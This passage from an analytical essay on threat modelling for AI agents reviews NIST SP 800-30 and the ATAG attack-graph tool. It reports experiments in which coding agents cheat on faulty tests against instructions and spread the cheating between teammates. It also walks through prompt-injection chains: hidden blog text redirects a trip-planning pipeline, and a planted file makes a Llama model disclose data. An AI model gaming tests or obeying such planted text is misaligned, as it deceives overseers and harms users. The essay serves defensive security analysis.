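Threat modelling is harder for the operator of an agent. Suppose the malware company sends an agent to research new malware on the web. A list of the agent's permissions would omit any access it might find for itself, such as through a flaw in somebody else's server. The ontology's three goals (tampering, denial of service and information disclosure) don't help much either, because the agent would break in only to complete the task the company had set.

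The company could instead profile the agent as if it were a hostile insider and work out what it could reach if it ignored its instructions. That would include every public website with a flaw that the agent could exploit, which is a good reason to allow connections only to approved sites. But the profile would not show how likely the agent is to misbehave.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

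Agents can also cause harm without breaking into anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but correct code failed one of them because the test was faulty. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to satisfy the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code.

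The table gives results from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always labelled "rejected" | 34% |

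The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions carried no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task was a programming problem that an agent could not fully pass without cheating, so the incentive to cheat was unusually strong. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

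Suppose the malware company has a team of agents write its data-validation component, and cheating code gets into the finished product. The agents' shared record is an asset, but nobody has tampered with it, because each entry is code that an agent submitted. The agents used only their authorised access. The nearest attack technique is prompt injection, which also changes an agent's behaviour through something it reads, but no one wrote the cheating code as an instruction.

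An `influences` link from the record to every agent that reads it would at least make the route visible. It would also be a reason to remove rejected code from the record instead of just labelling it. But an empty record is safer only if the instructions are right. With an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

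### Failures that nobody caused

The malware company takes some labels from other firms' antivirus products. If a faulty update to one product marks 400 harmless files as malware, the company's next classifier may learn the same mistake as if a bribed contractor had mislabelled them. The adapted ontology covers the contractor but not the update, which has no attacker, goal or attack technique.

Bitton and colleagues include defences against concept drift among their assets, but leave drift itself out of their threats.

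NIST's wider practice doesn't have this gap. Nine years before the preprint, NIST had listed four types of threat source in SP 800-30, and only the first involves an adversary.

| Type of source | Example at the malware company | What the analyst rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A contractor sells false labels | Capability, intent and targeting |
| Accidental | An engineer loads last year's labels by mistake | Range of effects |
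| Structural | Labelling software fails on a new file format | Range of effects |
| Environmental | A regional power cut stops the prediction service | Range of effects |

NIST also separates the source of a threat from the event it causes. A server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest error, a hardware fault or a power failure. This separation is useful when the cause is unknown. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) reported degraded performance in a service for running agents. The company was still investigating the problem. A customer following SP 800-30 could record the event and its effects immediately and add the source later.

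Likelihood is easier to estimate for accidents than for attacks, because analysts can count accidents but have to judge how likely an adversary is to attempt an attack. On NIST's scale, an error that happens between one and ten times a year has a moderate likelihood. If labelling software fails twice a year and each failure is highly likely to cause harm, the overall likelihood is also moderate.

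The adapted ontology could use this scheme by replacing "attacker" with "threat source" and requiring access, knowledge and goals only for adversarial sources. The scheme would then cover faulty labels and outages without other changes.

Drift fits the NIST ontology less well. NIST's structural threat sources include software that fails in circumstances outside its expected operating range, as an old classifier does on new malware. But a threat in SP 800-30 must involve unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service, and a classifier can slowly become outdated without any of these.

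Drift fits better among the *emergent vulnerabilities*, which NIST describes as arising naturally when a system's surroundings change. The company could record the classifier's falling detection rate as a vulnerability that grows until the next retraining. Ordinary software changes and deliberate changes by malware authors could both contribute to it, so the company would not have to decide which was responsible.

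### ATAG's extension for agents

A defender of the adapted ontology can fairly reply that every repair so far has added an entry or widened a definition, and that ontologies are meant to grow in this way. Bitton and colleagues themselves added attackers, capabilities and impact to the 2010 scheme. *ATAG* shows what a working extension for agents looks like. It gives MulVAL, the attack-graph tool, new facts that record:

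- which agent receives the user's request and which produces the final output
- which tools each agent can run
- which agents send each other messages and which share stored data
- which agents exchange data with outside services
- which language model each agent uses, and that model's known vulnerabilities
- which safeguards each agent lacks.

The researchers found no standard list of vulnerabilities in language models, so they started one. At publication it had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the tools and permissions involved, the security property harmed and, where known, the success rate. One record describes an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a recorded success rate of 64%. A malicious file planted among the documents the model retrieves leads it to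 disclose sensitive information.

The email responder was one of two test applications. The other plans trips with three agents in sequence. The first picks out the destination and dates, the second researches the place on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. The attacker adds a line to the user's request telling the application to favour a certain blog. Hidden text in the blog recommends a location the attacker chose, and the final itinerary sends the traveller there.

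MulVAL derives this attack in three steps, each of which depends on the one before:

1. The first agent is open to prompt injection, because it takes the user's input, lacks input checks and uses a model with a matching vulnerability.
2. The research agent will follow the planted instruction, because it receives the first agent's output, can reach the internet and uses a vulnerable model.
3. The itinerary agent will pass on misinformation, because it relies on the research agent, produces the final output and uses a vulnerable model.

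For both applications, MulVAL produced a graph containing the attack that the researchers had carried out. Because they wrote the rules for those two attack scenarios, this shows that the rules can express known attacks on agents, but not that they would find new ones.

The printed rules also have no condition for an attacker, so they apply no matter who supplies the harmful text, but they don't show how the text gets in. In the email responder, the first rule applies to the agent that receives the owner's request, such as "Handle today's emails", although the hostile text arrives through the mailbox. If the owner installed a filter that checked only these requests, and recorded that this agent now had input checks, the whole path would disappear from the graph even though the attacker's emails would still get through. The company would need a separate rule for agents that read outside content.

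The database also has no category for harm to outsiders, because it classifies impact only as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The researchers point out that the planted itinerary could lead to physical injury, but the facts for the trip planner record this danger to the traveller as a loss of integrity.

### Susceptibility is not a yes or no

*ATAG* records a model's vulnerability as either present or absent, so an attack that succeeds 2% of the time produces the same fact as one that succeeds 90% of the time. The software uses success rates only afterwards, when it calculates an agent's risk by multiplying the rate by the agent's number of connections, a rough stand-in for impact. This calculation can rank the attack paths, but it can't restore a path that the rules left out.

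A model that isn't in the database has no recorded vulnerabilities, so the graph for an application built on it may be empty. The newest model would then look safest. The company should treat a missing record as "unknown" and test the model before trusting the graph.

Safeguards raise the same difficulty. Under these rules, an agent with input checks counts as immune to the attacks those checks are meant to stop. But the chatbot defences that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested for *STRIDE-AI* still let 15% of attacks through.

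As with evasion, the malware company could replace the yes or no with a measured success rate. But an agent's rate also depends on its instructions, its tools and everything it has read, and this context keeps changing while the agent works. In one of Vaid's experiments, 44% of the agents running one OpenAI model cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained a single one. The model's parameters were the same in both cases.

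An analyst could add a condition to the rules so that an agent may cheat once it has seen another agent cheat. In a connected network of 256 agents with one cheater, MulVAL would then conclude that all 256 could cheat. That conclusion covers only what is possible and doesn't help the company choose between network designs. In Vaid's networks, about 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after cheating first spread. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the figure was 12%.

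The effect of a warning also depends on what the agents have already seen. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, and 82% when it was marked as accepted. MulVAL assumes that attackers never lose what they have gained, so it cannot represent a warning that arrives halfway through a task and works only on some agents.

The company should therefore test its agents together, because tests of single agents would have produced the 7% figure. The tests should use realistic records that include accepted mistakes, and the company should repeat them whenever it changes a model, tool or instruction.
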